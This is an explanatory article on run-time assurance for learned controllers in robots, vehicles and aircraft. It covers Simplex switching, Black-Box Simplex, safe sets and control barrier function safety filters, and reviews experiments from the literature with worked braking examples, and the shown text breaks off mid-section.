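# Switching between learned policies and backup controllers in drones, robots, vehicles and aircraft

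## Why a learned policy is given a backup

Run-time assurance is a way to keep a machine safe while a controller that nobody has proved safe steers it. A monitor checks the machine's state and checks each command before it reaches the motors or brakes. If a command would lead to a crash, either a simpler, better understood backup controller takes over or a filter changes the command. Engineers have fitted these systems to drones, walking robots, cars and fighter aircraft, and interest in them has grown as neural networks do more of the steering.

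A controller is a device or program that turns measurements into commands. Cruise control, for example, compares the car's speed many times a second with the speed the driver chose, and adjusts the throttle. A machine's state is the set of numbers needed to predict its motion, which for a car on a straight road are its position and speed. Traditionally, an engineer writes the controller's rule. A learned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, whose rule is learned in training instead and which nobody has verified to be safe.

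### Why a neural network resists proof

Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function that scores each action in each state, and the training program adjusts the network to increase the total reward over time. A designer who cannot specify how a four-legged robot should place its feet on loose gravel can still write a reward for moving forward without falling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) lists ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics among the companies that sell four-legged robots with learned policies, and it includes champion-level drone racing among the method's successes.

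Training raises a policy's reward, but *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) points out that it gives no formal guarantee about the finished controller. A policy can score well in a million simulated runs and still drive into a wall from a state that none of those runs visited.

By comparison, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a hand-written braking law. The robot can brake, stay put if already stopped, or accelerate along a curve if the nearest obstacle is farther away than a formula requires. Using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, the researchers proved that this robot never hits a stationary obstacle. The rule contains symbols instead of particular numbers, so one proof covers every speed, braking power and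 obstacle position. No amount of testing could establish this, because each test covers only the scenario that was run.

A neural network has no such short formula. In the most common design, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Each unit that could do either over the range of inputs in question doubles the number of cases a proof may have to consider. Researchers have built tools that prune these cases, and an annual competition compares them. Each task specifies a network, conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. The tool must either prove that the outputs always comply or find an input for which they don't. Some of the networks are large, including one with 138 million parameters, but that one is checked for whether small changes to an image's pixels can change its label. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as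 an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Proving that a network meets a requirement is harder when it controls a moving machine than when it classifies an image, because each command changes the state, the new state goes back into the network, and any looseness in the proof's estimates grows with each step. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, ran six tools on twelve standard tasks of this kind, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 control steps. The requirement holds in eight of the twelve. Their own tool, which solved the most tasks, certified six of those eight. None of the six tools could certify the quadrotor task or the spacecraft docking task.

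Even the successful proofs are narrow. The certified cruise control network has five layers of 20 units, and the proof covers five seconds of driving, starting at a speed between 30.0 and 30.2 m/s.

Cameras make verification harder because nobody knows how to define mathematically which images the world can produce. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, got around this for an emergency braking system by replacing the camera with a second network that generates an image for each distance to the obstacle. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulation found crashes in 3,463 cells, the verifier proved 2,669 safe, and 3,868 remained undecided. Akinwande and colleagues later settled 1,116 of the undecided cells, leaving 2,752, more than a quarter of the total. All of these proofs apply to generated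 images, so they don't show that the car is safe with a real camera.

Kresse and colleagues note that, even in principle, no algorithm can always work out exactly which states a system will reach if the system is sufficiently general and mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions. This limit applies equally to hand-written and learned controllers. In practice, the obstacles to a proof are size and the difficulty of stating the requirement at all, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both among the field's current challenges. A failed proof also doesn't mean that the policy is dangerous, because the tool's estimates may simply have been too loose.

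### Policy, monitor and backup

Run-time assurance sidesteps the problem by leaving the policy unverified and proving something about the parts around it. The arrangement looks like this:

```
sensors → learned policy → proposed command → monitor → motors and brakes
sensors → backup controller → safe command → monitor
sensors → state of the machine → monitor
```

The monitor checks the proposed command against the state. If the command is harmless, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the motors and brakes receive a safer one. Names for the parts vary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call the policy's role the "primary controller", while *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses "fallback policy" for the backup.

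Intervention takes two forms. In the Simplex architecture, a switch gives the backup controller full control of the machine. A safety filter leaves the policy in control and changes its commands only as much as safety requires, often using a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the machine may approach danger.

Hobbs and colleagues stress that a backup lets engineers argue that the system is safe without assuming anything about how the primary controller works inside. The argument therefore gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and engineers needn't repeat it after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the backup layer is no substitute for having some confidence in the policy itself.

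### Obeying the rules and being safe

A monitor that checks only whether the machine is breaking a rule will catch the problem too late.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never come within 30 metres of each other. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule, which here means every state with a separation of at least 30 metres. A wingman 31 metres away and closing fast is in the constraint set, but may already be unable to turn, climb or descend in time to keep the required distance.

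Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs two seconds to stop and covers 10 metres in that time, because its average speed while braking is 5 m/s. If it is only 8 metres from the wall, it will crash however a controller uses the brakes, even though it has not yet touched anything or broken any rule. With full braking from that point, it reaches the wall about 1.1 seconds later, still moving at about 4.5 m/s.

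In general, a machine with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If d is the distance to the wall, the constraint set is d ≥ 0, while the safe set is

d ≥ v²/(2a).

The safe set contains the states from which an available control law can keep the machine inside the constraint set indefinitely. At distance d, the highest safe speed is √(2ad), where a is the braking deceleration. At 8 metres this is about 8.9 m/s, and the robot was only about 1 m/s faster.

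The safe set is useful because it is forward invariant. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a machine that starts in the set never leaves it. The robot's spare distance is m = d − v²/(2a). Under full braking, d and the stopping distance v²/(2a) both shrink at the rate v, so m stays constant. If m starts at zero or above, it is still zero or above when the robot stops, and the robot then stays at rest. The constraint set is not forward invariant, because the robot at 8 metres starts inside it and still hits the wall.

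Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the machine and its controller. If the backup braked at only 2.5 m/s², every stopping distance would double and the safe set would shrink. A backup can bring a ground vehicle or a hovering drone to a stop, but not a fixed-wing aircraft in flight. Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that put such an aircraft into a circle it can fly safely, or a spacecraft into a safe orbit.

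A monitor has to look ahead because of this gap between the two sets. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes a car whose steering is wrong for a fraction of a second in a bend. The car is still on the road when the error ends, but it may be in a state from which it cannot avoid leaving the road.

### What the backup promises

The backup will keep the machine in the constraint set if the machine is in the safe set when the backup takes over and the assumptions behind the safe set are true. The main assumptions are that the model of the machine and its surroundings is correct, the sensors are sound, the actuators are powerful enough (here, the brakes are as strong as the formula supposes), and the backup takes over in time.

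The bare formula tolerates little error. In the calculations below, the monitor triggers full braking when it measures exactly 10 metres to the obstacle, the minimum stopping distance the formula gives for a robot moving at 10 m/s.

| What differs from the assumptions | Speed of the robot at contact |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 m/s |
| Model: the obstacle is a person walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s | 4.2 m/s |
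| Sensors: the measured distance is 1 metre too long | 3.2 m/s |
| Actuators: the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s², half of what they should | 7.1 m/s |
| Timing: braking starts 0.2 seconds late | 4.5 m/s |

Designers respond by adding margin, and the proof of Mitsch and colleagues shows what an honest margin looks like. Their robot makes a new decision only every ε seconds and might spend that whole interval accelerating at its maximum rate A. This adds

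(A/a + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

to the stopping distance. With A = 5 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the example robot needs another 2.05 metres. If obstacles can approach at up to 1.5 m/s, it needs 3.3 metres more, for a total of about 15.4 metres, half as much again as the bare formula gives. The promise gets weaker too. With moving obstacles the theorem guarantees only that the robot isn't driving when contact occurs, because nothing the robot does can stop somebody from walking into it.

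Margins of this kind cover only errors that somebody has put a bound on. Hobbs and colleagues state that when the real machine deviates significantly from the model, guarantees from the model are invalid. Wabersich and colleagues assume direct measurements of the state at all times, which real machines rarely have. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls for up-to-date estimates of the state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and enough lead time to cover the delays of sensing and switching. The hard part of verification therefore shifts from the inside of the network to the match between a simple model and the world. This is usually preferable, because engineers can measure braking distances and sensor errors.

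### Grades of evidence

A proof can't settle whether its own model is realistic, so the case for any particular backup rests on what happened when it ran. Such results come in four grades:

- Simulation: both the machine and its surroundings are software. Runs are cheap (Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 for each of their 10,000 cells), but a simulator can share the mistakes of the model behind the backup.
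- Laboratory hardware: a real machine runs in a controlled space. Friction, delay and sensor noise are real, while the floor, the lighting and the obstacles are of the experimenters' choosing.
- Supervised field test: the machine runs on a test range, a road or in open airspace, with a safety driver, a pilot or an engineer ready to step in.
- Daily operation: ordinary users run the machine for its ordinary purpose, under conditions that nobody arranged.

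Tang and colleagues use a finer scale for learned robot policies, with six levels: simulation only, limited laboratory conditions, diverse laboratory conditions, confined real-world conditions, diverse real-world conditions, and commercial products. They add that many papers describe only a single real-world trial, which is a reason to check how many runs a result is based on as well as where they took place.

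Daily operation is the most realistic grade of evidence, but whether a backup prevented a crash is often a matter of judgement, because nobody can rerun the event without it. Researchers can rerun a simulated event without the backup and find out in seconds, at least for the simulated machine.

Much of the evidence from daily operation comes from production aircraft and cars, where the safety layer usually overrides a human. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters began to carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in autumn 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Automatic emergency braking does a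 similar job in cars when a driver fails to brake.

This evidence bears on learned policies because the monitor and the backup work the same way whatever issues the commands. Wabersich and colleagues treat a human, a hand-designed controller and a learned one as interchangeable sources of a safety filter's input commands. The evidence is a less reliable guide to how often they have to intervene, because an alert pilot spends little of most flights close to the edge of the safe set, while a policy trained for speed may run along that edge if the reward is higher there.

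## The Simplex architecture: switching to a trusted controller

The most direct way to use a backup controller is to give it full control of the machine when the learned policy is about to cause trouble. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 1994 as the Simplex architecture, and later papers often cite Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" for it. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the design, which was not originally meant for neural networks, to engineers who wanted to test complicated new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running.

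In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compare the Simplex architecture to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor could still prevent a crash.

The monitor applies this test many times a second. It takes the policy's next command, works out what state the machine would be in after one control period (the interval between commands), and checks whether that state is in the backup's safe set. If it is, the command goes through. If it isn't, the monitor makes a forward switch, which transfers control from the policy to the backup. Let x′ be the predicted state and h a function that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The rule is then

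use the policy's command if h(x′) ≥ 0; otherwise use the backup.

For a machine heading for a wall, h can be the spare distance d − v²/(2a) from the earlier braking example. The backup acts when h is small.

The rule works because the monitor rejects a bad command before the machine carries it out. The machine is still in the safe set because the monitor approved the previous command, so the backup can keep it safe. Musau and colleagues point out that a monitor that always chose the backup would be just as safe. A good switching rule therefore also has to leave the policy in charge as much as possible.

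### Three ways to compute the forward switch

Suppose a rover is 12 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s. The policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², each control period lasts 0.1 seconds, and the backup controller can brake at 5 m/s².

| | At the start | After the first command | After a second command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10.0 m/s | 10.2 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| Distance left | 12.00 m | 10.99 m | 9.96 m |
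| Distance needed to stop | 10.00 m | 10.40 m | 10.82 m |

The monitor allows the first command because it leaves the rover more room than it needs. It blocks the second, which would leave the rover 0.86 metres less than it needs. The backup controller brakes from 10.99 metres instead, and the rover stops 0.59 metres from the wall.

This method simulates one step ahead, which requires a model of the machine and the policy's actual command. A monitor that tested only the rover's current position and speed would allow the second command, because at 10.99 metres the rover is still in the safe set. By the next check the rover would be outside the set and would hit the wall at about 2.9 m/s despite full braking.

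Designers who want to avoid the simulation can shrink the safe set instead. They calculate the most spare distance any command could use up in one period, and the monitor switches to the backup as soon as less than that is left. This is the margin from the proof by Mitsch and colleagues. If the rover's maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², the margin is 1.41 metres at 10 m/s and 1.44 metres at 10.2 m/s. The rover starts with 2 metres to spare, so the policy keeps control. After the first command it has 0.59 metres to spare, so the backup takes over.

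The two methods agree here because the policy commands maximum acceleration. If its second command had been to brake at 3 m/s², the one-step simulation would have allowed it, since the rover would have had 9.98 metres left and needed 9.80. A monitor using the shrunken set would still have switched, because the set does not depend on the command.

Both methods assume that the monitor has an exact measurement of the state. A monitor can instead allow for uncertainty by using a reachable set, which contains every state the machine could reach given the uncertainty about its starting state, its response to commands and any disturbances on the way. The monitor approves a command only if every state in the set is safe. Suppose the rover's measured distance could be wrong by 0.2 metres and its measured speed by 0.2 m/s. In the worst case it starts 11.8 metres from the wall at 10.2 m/s. The first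 command would then leave it 10.77 metres from the wall when it needs 10.82 metres to stop, so the monitor now rejects that command.

### Explicit and implicit safe sets

Each of these checks needs a way to tell whether a state is safe. Engineers work out an explicit safe set beforehand and store it as a formula, such as the rover's stopping-distance formula, or as a table or a shape. An implicit safe set has no stored description. The monitor simulates the backup from the state in question and accepts it if the simulated machine breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest. Hobbs and colleagues suggest the implicit form where the safe set is hard to write down but the backup is simple to describe, such as slamming on a car's brakes.

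For the rover, the explicit check is a single comparison. The implicit check simulates 21 control periods of braking, about two seconds, and the monitor has to finish this simulation within each 0.1-second period.

Explicit sets are quick to check but hard to compute beforehand, so designers usually settle for an approximation, commonly the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the true region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that such fixed shapes leave out many recoverable states when the machine is nonlinear, so the backup takes over too early. Calculating reachable sets online avoids some of this because it covers only the current situation, but the calculation may take longer than the control period allows. It is also conservative, because the program encloses each curved set in a simpler shape such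 as a box, and the excess grows from step to step.

In *Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller*, Lal, McKinnis and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit of a larger explicit set. Their fixed-wing aircraft used a neural network policy and a standard linear backup controller. They began with a safe zone taken from past flights without problems, with limits such as a maximum roll of 45 degrees. They then ran the equations for the aircraft's motion under the backup controller backwards in time to find the states outside the zone from which the backup would return the aircraft to it within a time limit.

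The test was a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real flight computer runs its code while equations stand in for the aircraft. The network was in charge for 3,181 of 3,401 samples (93.5%) with the shortest time limit, and for 3,345 (98.4%) with a limit seven times as long. A longer limit weakens the safety guarantee, because the aircraft may leave the original zone, and even stall, as long as it can recover within the limit. The test also favored the network, which had trained on equations much like the simulator's and rarely did anything unsafe. The researchers had to design an odd course with sharp turns to provoke any switching.

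Lal and colleagues had more trouble with delay and sensing. A switch that uses slightly old data can leave the network in control too long, so they rewrote their Python code in C++ to make it faster. Low-cost aircraft also can't directly measure the angle at which the air meets the wing, so they estimate it with a filter. The estimate can be badly wrong when the aircraft is far from steady flight, which is when switching most depends on a correct value.

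### Black-Box Simplex

In ordinary Simplex somebody has to verify the backup. For a linear machine with linear limits, engineers can compute a suitable backup and switching rule by a standard method. For nonlinear machines no such direct method exists, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their design does without a verified backup by having the monitor check each plan before the machine depends on it. In every control period:

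1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a list of commands that begins with the policy's command and ends in something the machine can do forever, such as standing still.
3. The monitor simulates the list. If the simulated machine never breaks a rule, the list replaces the one in storage. Otherwise the old list stays.
4. The machine carries out the first command in storage, and the monitor crosses it off.

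The first list for the rover would be "accelerate for one period, then brake to a stop and stay there". In simulation, the rover stops short of the wall, so the monitor stores the list and the rover accelerates. The second list begins with another acceleration, and in simulation the rover hits the wall. The monitor therefore rejects this list, and the rover carries out the next stored command, which is to brake. The rover would still stop 0.59 metres from the wall even if the backup were a neural network that had just crashed or produced nonsense.

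Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the policy and the backup do, provided that it starts with a safe list of commands and the monitor accepts only safe lists. The proof is by induction. The stored list stays safe because only another safe list can replace it, and carrying out the first command of a safe list leaves a safe list.

A monitor that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, so a second theorem covers transparency. The machine carries out the policy's command at every step if every command from the policy is recoverable, the backup always finds a safe list when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe list. The second condition is hard for an unverified backup to meet. In practice, a poor backup makes the machine slower or more cautious, but not less safe.

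The monitor and its model of the machine must still be correct. If a check takes too long, the monitor abandons it and uses the stored list, which again reduces performance but not safety. Disturbances are harder to handle because a stored list can't react to a gust of wind. The monitor therefore has to show that the list is safe under every gust the model allows, and a longer list needs more room.

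In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle from its edge. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew alone, but with Black-Box Simplex all 15 crossed while keeping 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like traffic on a roundabout. The monitor accepts a new safe list as soon as one arrives, so the policy can regain control one period after a refusal. Other designs, such as Neural Simplex, have a separate rule for returning control to the policy.

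### Certification

Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's requirement that safety violations be "extremely improbable", meaning no more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Flight testing can't demonstrate this for a neural network, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. They describe run-time assurance as a near-term route to certification because the learned policy no longer has to meet the traditional software standards.

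The standards organization ASTM International has turned this idea into a standard practice, F3269. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The standard describes how to use run-time assurance to bound the behavior of a function that is too complex for conventional certification. It gives manufacturers an agreed structure for the safety case, but the aviation authority still decides whether the case is good enough.

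Researchers now propose the same structure for machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image recognition. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) puts a Simplex switch at the bottom of its scheme, below foundation models that help with perception and planning but do not control the machine directly.

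If the safety argument depends on the backup controller, that controller must also keep working when the learned policy's software fails. If both run on the same computer and the policy freezes it, the backup stops too.

### Separate computers on a Kansas aircraft

In *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Vivekanandan, at the University of Kansas, gave each controller its own computer aboard a small glider. The main controller was an engineered autopilot, not a learned policy, and ran under Linux on a four-core 2.3 GHz processor. The backup controller and the switching logic ran on an Arduino, a simple board with one 80 MHz core and no operating system. Vivekanandan chose the slower chip because simpler chips suffer fewer errors from cosmic rays and simpler software is easier to check.

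Vivekanandan, Garcia and colleagues presented an early version of the switching logic in slides with the same title. That version detected crashes, late outputs and invalid numbers, but could not detect unsafe states. The later thesis adds limits on the aircraft's behavior, such as keeping the airspeed above stall speed and the altitude below 400 feet. These limits apply to the present state, so they describe a constraint set, not a safe set.

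In a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, Vivekanandan killed the main controller 100 seconds into the run. The Arduino detected that the outputs had stopped and switched control to the backup. The main controller restarted about 30 seconds later and regained control once its outputs had settled.

The real flight tested much less, because Vivekanandan disabled the backup and the switching logic. An operator on the ground switched by hand between two autopilots on the main computer, and the recordings show no jolt at any switch. This is evidence that an aircraft can change controllers smoothly in mid-air when both are working, but it doesn't show that the monitor would have caught a failure.

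The project also had faults in its trusted parts. The first model of the simple backup controller divided by zero, but only for certain sensor readings. During the flight tests, the aircraft's canopy pressed on a cable and cut power to the hub that connected the sensors.

### A pendulum and a rover on divided chips

A second computer adds weight and uses power. Nesti and colleagues put both controllers on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs in one virtual machine, while the monitor and the backup run in the other, the only one that can command the motors. Both trials used laboratory hardware.

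The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright by swinging the horizontal arm beneath it. The network had 769 parameters, and the backup was a linear controller. The safe set was an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where x lists the angles and speeds of the pole and the arm, measured from the balanced position, and P is a matrix chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The monitor uses xᵀPx as an index of instability, switching to the backup when it reaches 1 and returning control to the network when it falls below 0.1. In the reported run, a push drove the pendulum toward instability while the network was in control, the backup took over and steadied the pole, and the network then resumed.

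Nesti and colleagues admit that a guarantee requires the one-step prediction, which they left out because time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. Their decision is understandable given the timings. Computing the index took less than half a microsecond, but the full loop through both virtual machines took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond period. No failure occurred in their experiments. In effect, the gap between the ellipsoid and the true region served the purpose of a shrunken set, though nobody had calculated whether the gap was big enough.

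The second machine was a four-wheeled rover in a corridor about two metres wide. The researchers replaced the mathematical safe set with three zones around the rover, which they sized by experiment because the wheels slipped. The backup capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover and kept it stopped until a person acknowledged the stop. Only the stop is a true Simplex switch, because the network keeps steering under the speed caps.

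When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 0.1-second sensor period. In another run, the researchers imitated a cyberattack by doubling the network's output, to as much as 2 m/s. The rover wove from side to side and the zones repeatedly capped its speed, but it reached the end of the corridor without stopping.

The front zones had passed a test at about 3 m/s, close to the rover's top speed. The researchers made the side zones smaller because full-sized ones would have caused constant false stops in such a narrow corridor. They justified the smaller size by the network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. One successful run at 2 m/s is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough.

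### A delivery robot that drives like its backup

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex controller for ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. The robot had to follow a path along a two-metre sidewalk without straying more than 1 metre from it. They trained the policy with reinforcement learning. The backup drove at no more than 0.5 m/s and used pure pursuit, a simple method that steers toward a point on the path a fixed distance ahead.

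To find the backup's safe set, the researchers simulated it from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. From the states they accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. It could move at most 0.05 metres in one control period, so they lowered the limit to 0.631 metres and skipped the one-step simulation. After a switch, the backup keeps control for a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, the longest it took to settle the robot on the path.

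They then compared controllers in 480 simulated runs. On a square course, the policy strayed up to 1.375 metres alone and 0.708 with Simplex. A deliberately undertrained policy strayed up to 2.753 metres alone and 0.936 with Simplex. Every Simplex run stayed within the 1-metre rule, but only because the researchers had started with a margin. The 0.936 metres was well beyond the 0.681 predicted from the 1.2 million simulations, so the calculated safe set was wrong for this course, which had sharper corners than the random paths.

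On the same course, the policy alone averaged 0.730 m/s, the backup alone 0.490 m/s, and the two combined 0.492 m/s, so Simplex removed nearly all of the policy's speed advantage. Much of this loss came from the dwell time of 12.45 seconds, because the backup covers about 6 metres in that time at 0.5 m/s and the sides of the square were only 7.5 or 10 metres long. On a gently curving course, the policy rarely triggered the monitor and kept its speed.

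The researchers also ran the undertrained policy with Simplex on a real robot outdoors. They published that run only as a video, so all the measured results come from simulation.

### A racing car that the backup mostly drove

The trial with the fullest record of switching on real hardware used F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested four learned policies. Two imitated a conventional controller, one from camera images and one from lidar (laser distance measurements). The other two were trained by reinforcement learning with lidar. The policies controlled only the steering, while the car held a constant speed.

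Twenty times a second, the monitor calculates every position the car could reach if it held the policy's steering command for one second. It encloses these positions in a chain of boxes and checks whether any box overlaps a wall or obstacle. The monitor has 25 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond period for this calculation. If time remains, it repeats the calculation with time steps half as long, which gives tighter boxes and fewer false alarms. If an overlap persists, the monitor hands the car to a backup controller that steers for gaps between obstacles. The policy regains control after 25 consecutive safe periods, or 1.25 seconds.

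The car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs with six traffic cones on the track. More than half of those collisions happened at the highest speed with the two imitating policies, and a forecast longer than one second eliminated them. The researchers had not verified the backup controller, so the monitor could switch to it when a crash was already unavoidable.

There were no collisions in 80 runs on laboratory hardware without obstacles. The improvement over the simulation is less impressive than it seems, because the learned policy was in control for only part of the time. The table gives the average share of time it was in control at 1 m/s on an empty track.

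| Learned policy | In simulation | On the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, camera | 78.6% | 10.0% |
| Imitation, lidar | 94.8% | 14.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, neural network | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, linear policy | 50.0% | 23.6% |

Across all the hardware settings, the neural network's average share of driving time ranged from 9.3% to 26.2%. The backup drove about three-quarters of the time or more, so the clean record is better evidence that the gap-following backup is safe than that the monitor can rescue a car from a neural network's mistakes.

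Musau and colleagues name the size of the track as the main difficulty, although the policies also adapted poorly to the real car. Most of the track was less than 1 metre wide, compared with at least 2 metres in simulation. At 1 m/s, a forecast that holds the steering fixed for one second extends a metre ahead. On a narrow, winding track, that forecast path will usually hit a wall, even though a real driver would have turned the wheel by then. The researchers would like to forecast the policy's later commands too, but for the camera policy they would first have to predict what the camera will see.

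Even in simulation, the neural network trained with reinforcement learning was rarely in control. Its training had rewarded fast laps, so it took corners aggressively, and the monitor kept flagging its commands as unsafe.

The 2022 follow-up by Musau and colleagues adds a moving opponent. The monitor forecasts a second set of boxes for the other car and switches if the two sets overlap. It assumes the opponent will keep its speed and direction throughout the forecast, which is reasonable on a straight but doubtful in a bend.

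### Choosing among several backups

In the racing car and the delivery robot, the monitor took control away from the policy mainly because its estimate of which situations were still recoverable was too cautious. One remedy is to describe more accurately what the backup can do. Another is to carry more than one backup, which Jäger and colleagues suggested in 2025 and built in 2026.

Their 2026 design adapts the backup's safe set to the robot's circumstances. A robot can recover from a larger error on a straight path than in a tight bend, so a single set covering both would have to be small enough for the bend. The researchers divide the range of conditions into parts and certify a safe set for each in two stages. They first prove that any two nearby motions of the robot within a small core region converge, so that errors die out. They then calculate which states outside the core are sure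 to reach it and add those to the set. As the robot drives, the monitor assembles the safe set for the current conditions.

With several backups aboard, the monitor can also select the one that will recover fastest, or change from one to another during a recovery. Switching between controllers can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable alone, so the design includes dwell times, the minimum periods a backup must run before the next switch.

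Jäger and colleagues tested the system in two kinds of simulation and then on a real robot whose policy was a network trained by imitation. The system stayed safe when they injected faults. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to make a decision and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the control period. Designers have to leave time for the worst case, which was almost 150 times the average.

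## Safety filters: changing the command instead of the controller

A Simplex switch gives full control to either the learned policy or the backup controller. If the learned policy commands a car to accelerate a little too hard, the monitor switches to the backup controller, even though a slightly gentler acceleration would have been safe. A safety filter instead replaces the unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

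Wabersich and colleagues describe an ideal filter that would keep the machine in the constraint set forever while minimizing the total change it makes to commands over all future time. Nobody can build this filter, because it would require knowing the policy's future commands. Practical filters correct only the present command, and they differ mainly in how they determine which commands are safe.

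### The barrier condition

The most direct method uses a control barrier function, h(x). As in the Simplex switching rule, h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, so the filter has to stop h from falling below zero. Nagumo's 1942 theorem shows that a machine stays in the set exactly when ḣ, the rate at which h changes, is at least zero everywhere on the edge. A filter based on this alone would do nothing until the machine reached the edge and would then have to change the command abruptly. Some earlier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, which is too strict because a car 200 metres behind another could never close the distance.

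Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, chose a condition between these two:

ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here α is a positive constant, in units of 1/second, that the designer chooses. (The general version replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Deep inside the set, where h is large, it can fall quickly, but it can fall only slowly near the edge and cannot fall at all on the edge.

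In the worst case, ḣ equals −αh at every moment, so h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks but never reaches zero. With α = 0.5 per second, the margin halves every 1.4 seconds at the fastest. If the machine starts outside the set, h is negative, so −αh is positive and the condition forces h to rise.

### Picking the nearest command

The command enters through ḣ. For a large class of machines, the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. In each control period the filter solves this problem:

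minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² over all u in U,

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

- u_policy is the command that the learned policy proposed, and ‖u − u_policy‖² is the squared size of the change.
- U contains the commands that the machine can carry out, such as accelerations within the limits of its engine and brakes.
- f(x) is how the state would change with a command of zero, and g(x) is the effect of the command.
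- ∇h(x), the gradient, lists how much h changes when each part of the state changes a little. Its product with the rate of change of the state is ḣ.

The filter minimizes a squared quantity subject to a condition that is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. If u_policy already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Ames and colleagues also put the driving goal into the program. In their simulations of adaptive cruise control, reaching the driver's chosen speed is a soft constraint, which the program can relax, while the barrier condition is a hard constraint. They prove that the resulting commands vary continuously with the state, which helps avoid chattering.

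### A car behind a slower car

Suppose a car must stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the car in front. With gap d and speed v, the barrier function is

h = d − 1.5v.

The gap changes at the rate v_lead − v, where v_lead is the speed of the car in front. If the command is an acceleration a, then ḣ = v_lead − v − 1.5a. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ [(v_lead − v) + α(d − 1.5v)] / 1.5.

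With a single command, the quadratic program reduces to taking the smaller of the policy's acceleration and this cap.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s behind one at 22 m/s, with a gap of 45 metres and α = 0.5. The rule requires 37.5 metres, so h is 7.5 metres and the cap is (−3 + 3.75)/1.5 = 0.5 m/s². If the policy commands 0.3 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. If it commands 1 m/s², the filter reduces the command to 0.5 m/s². At a gap of 40 metres, h is 2.5 metres and the cap becomes (−3 + 1.25)/1.5 = −1.17 m/s². The filter now makes the car brake, although the gap is still larger than the rule requires.

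The choice of α decides how early this happens. The table gives the cap on acceleration, in m/s², at the same two speeds.

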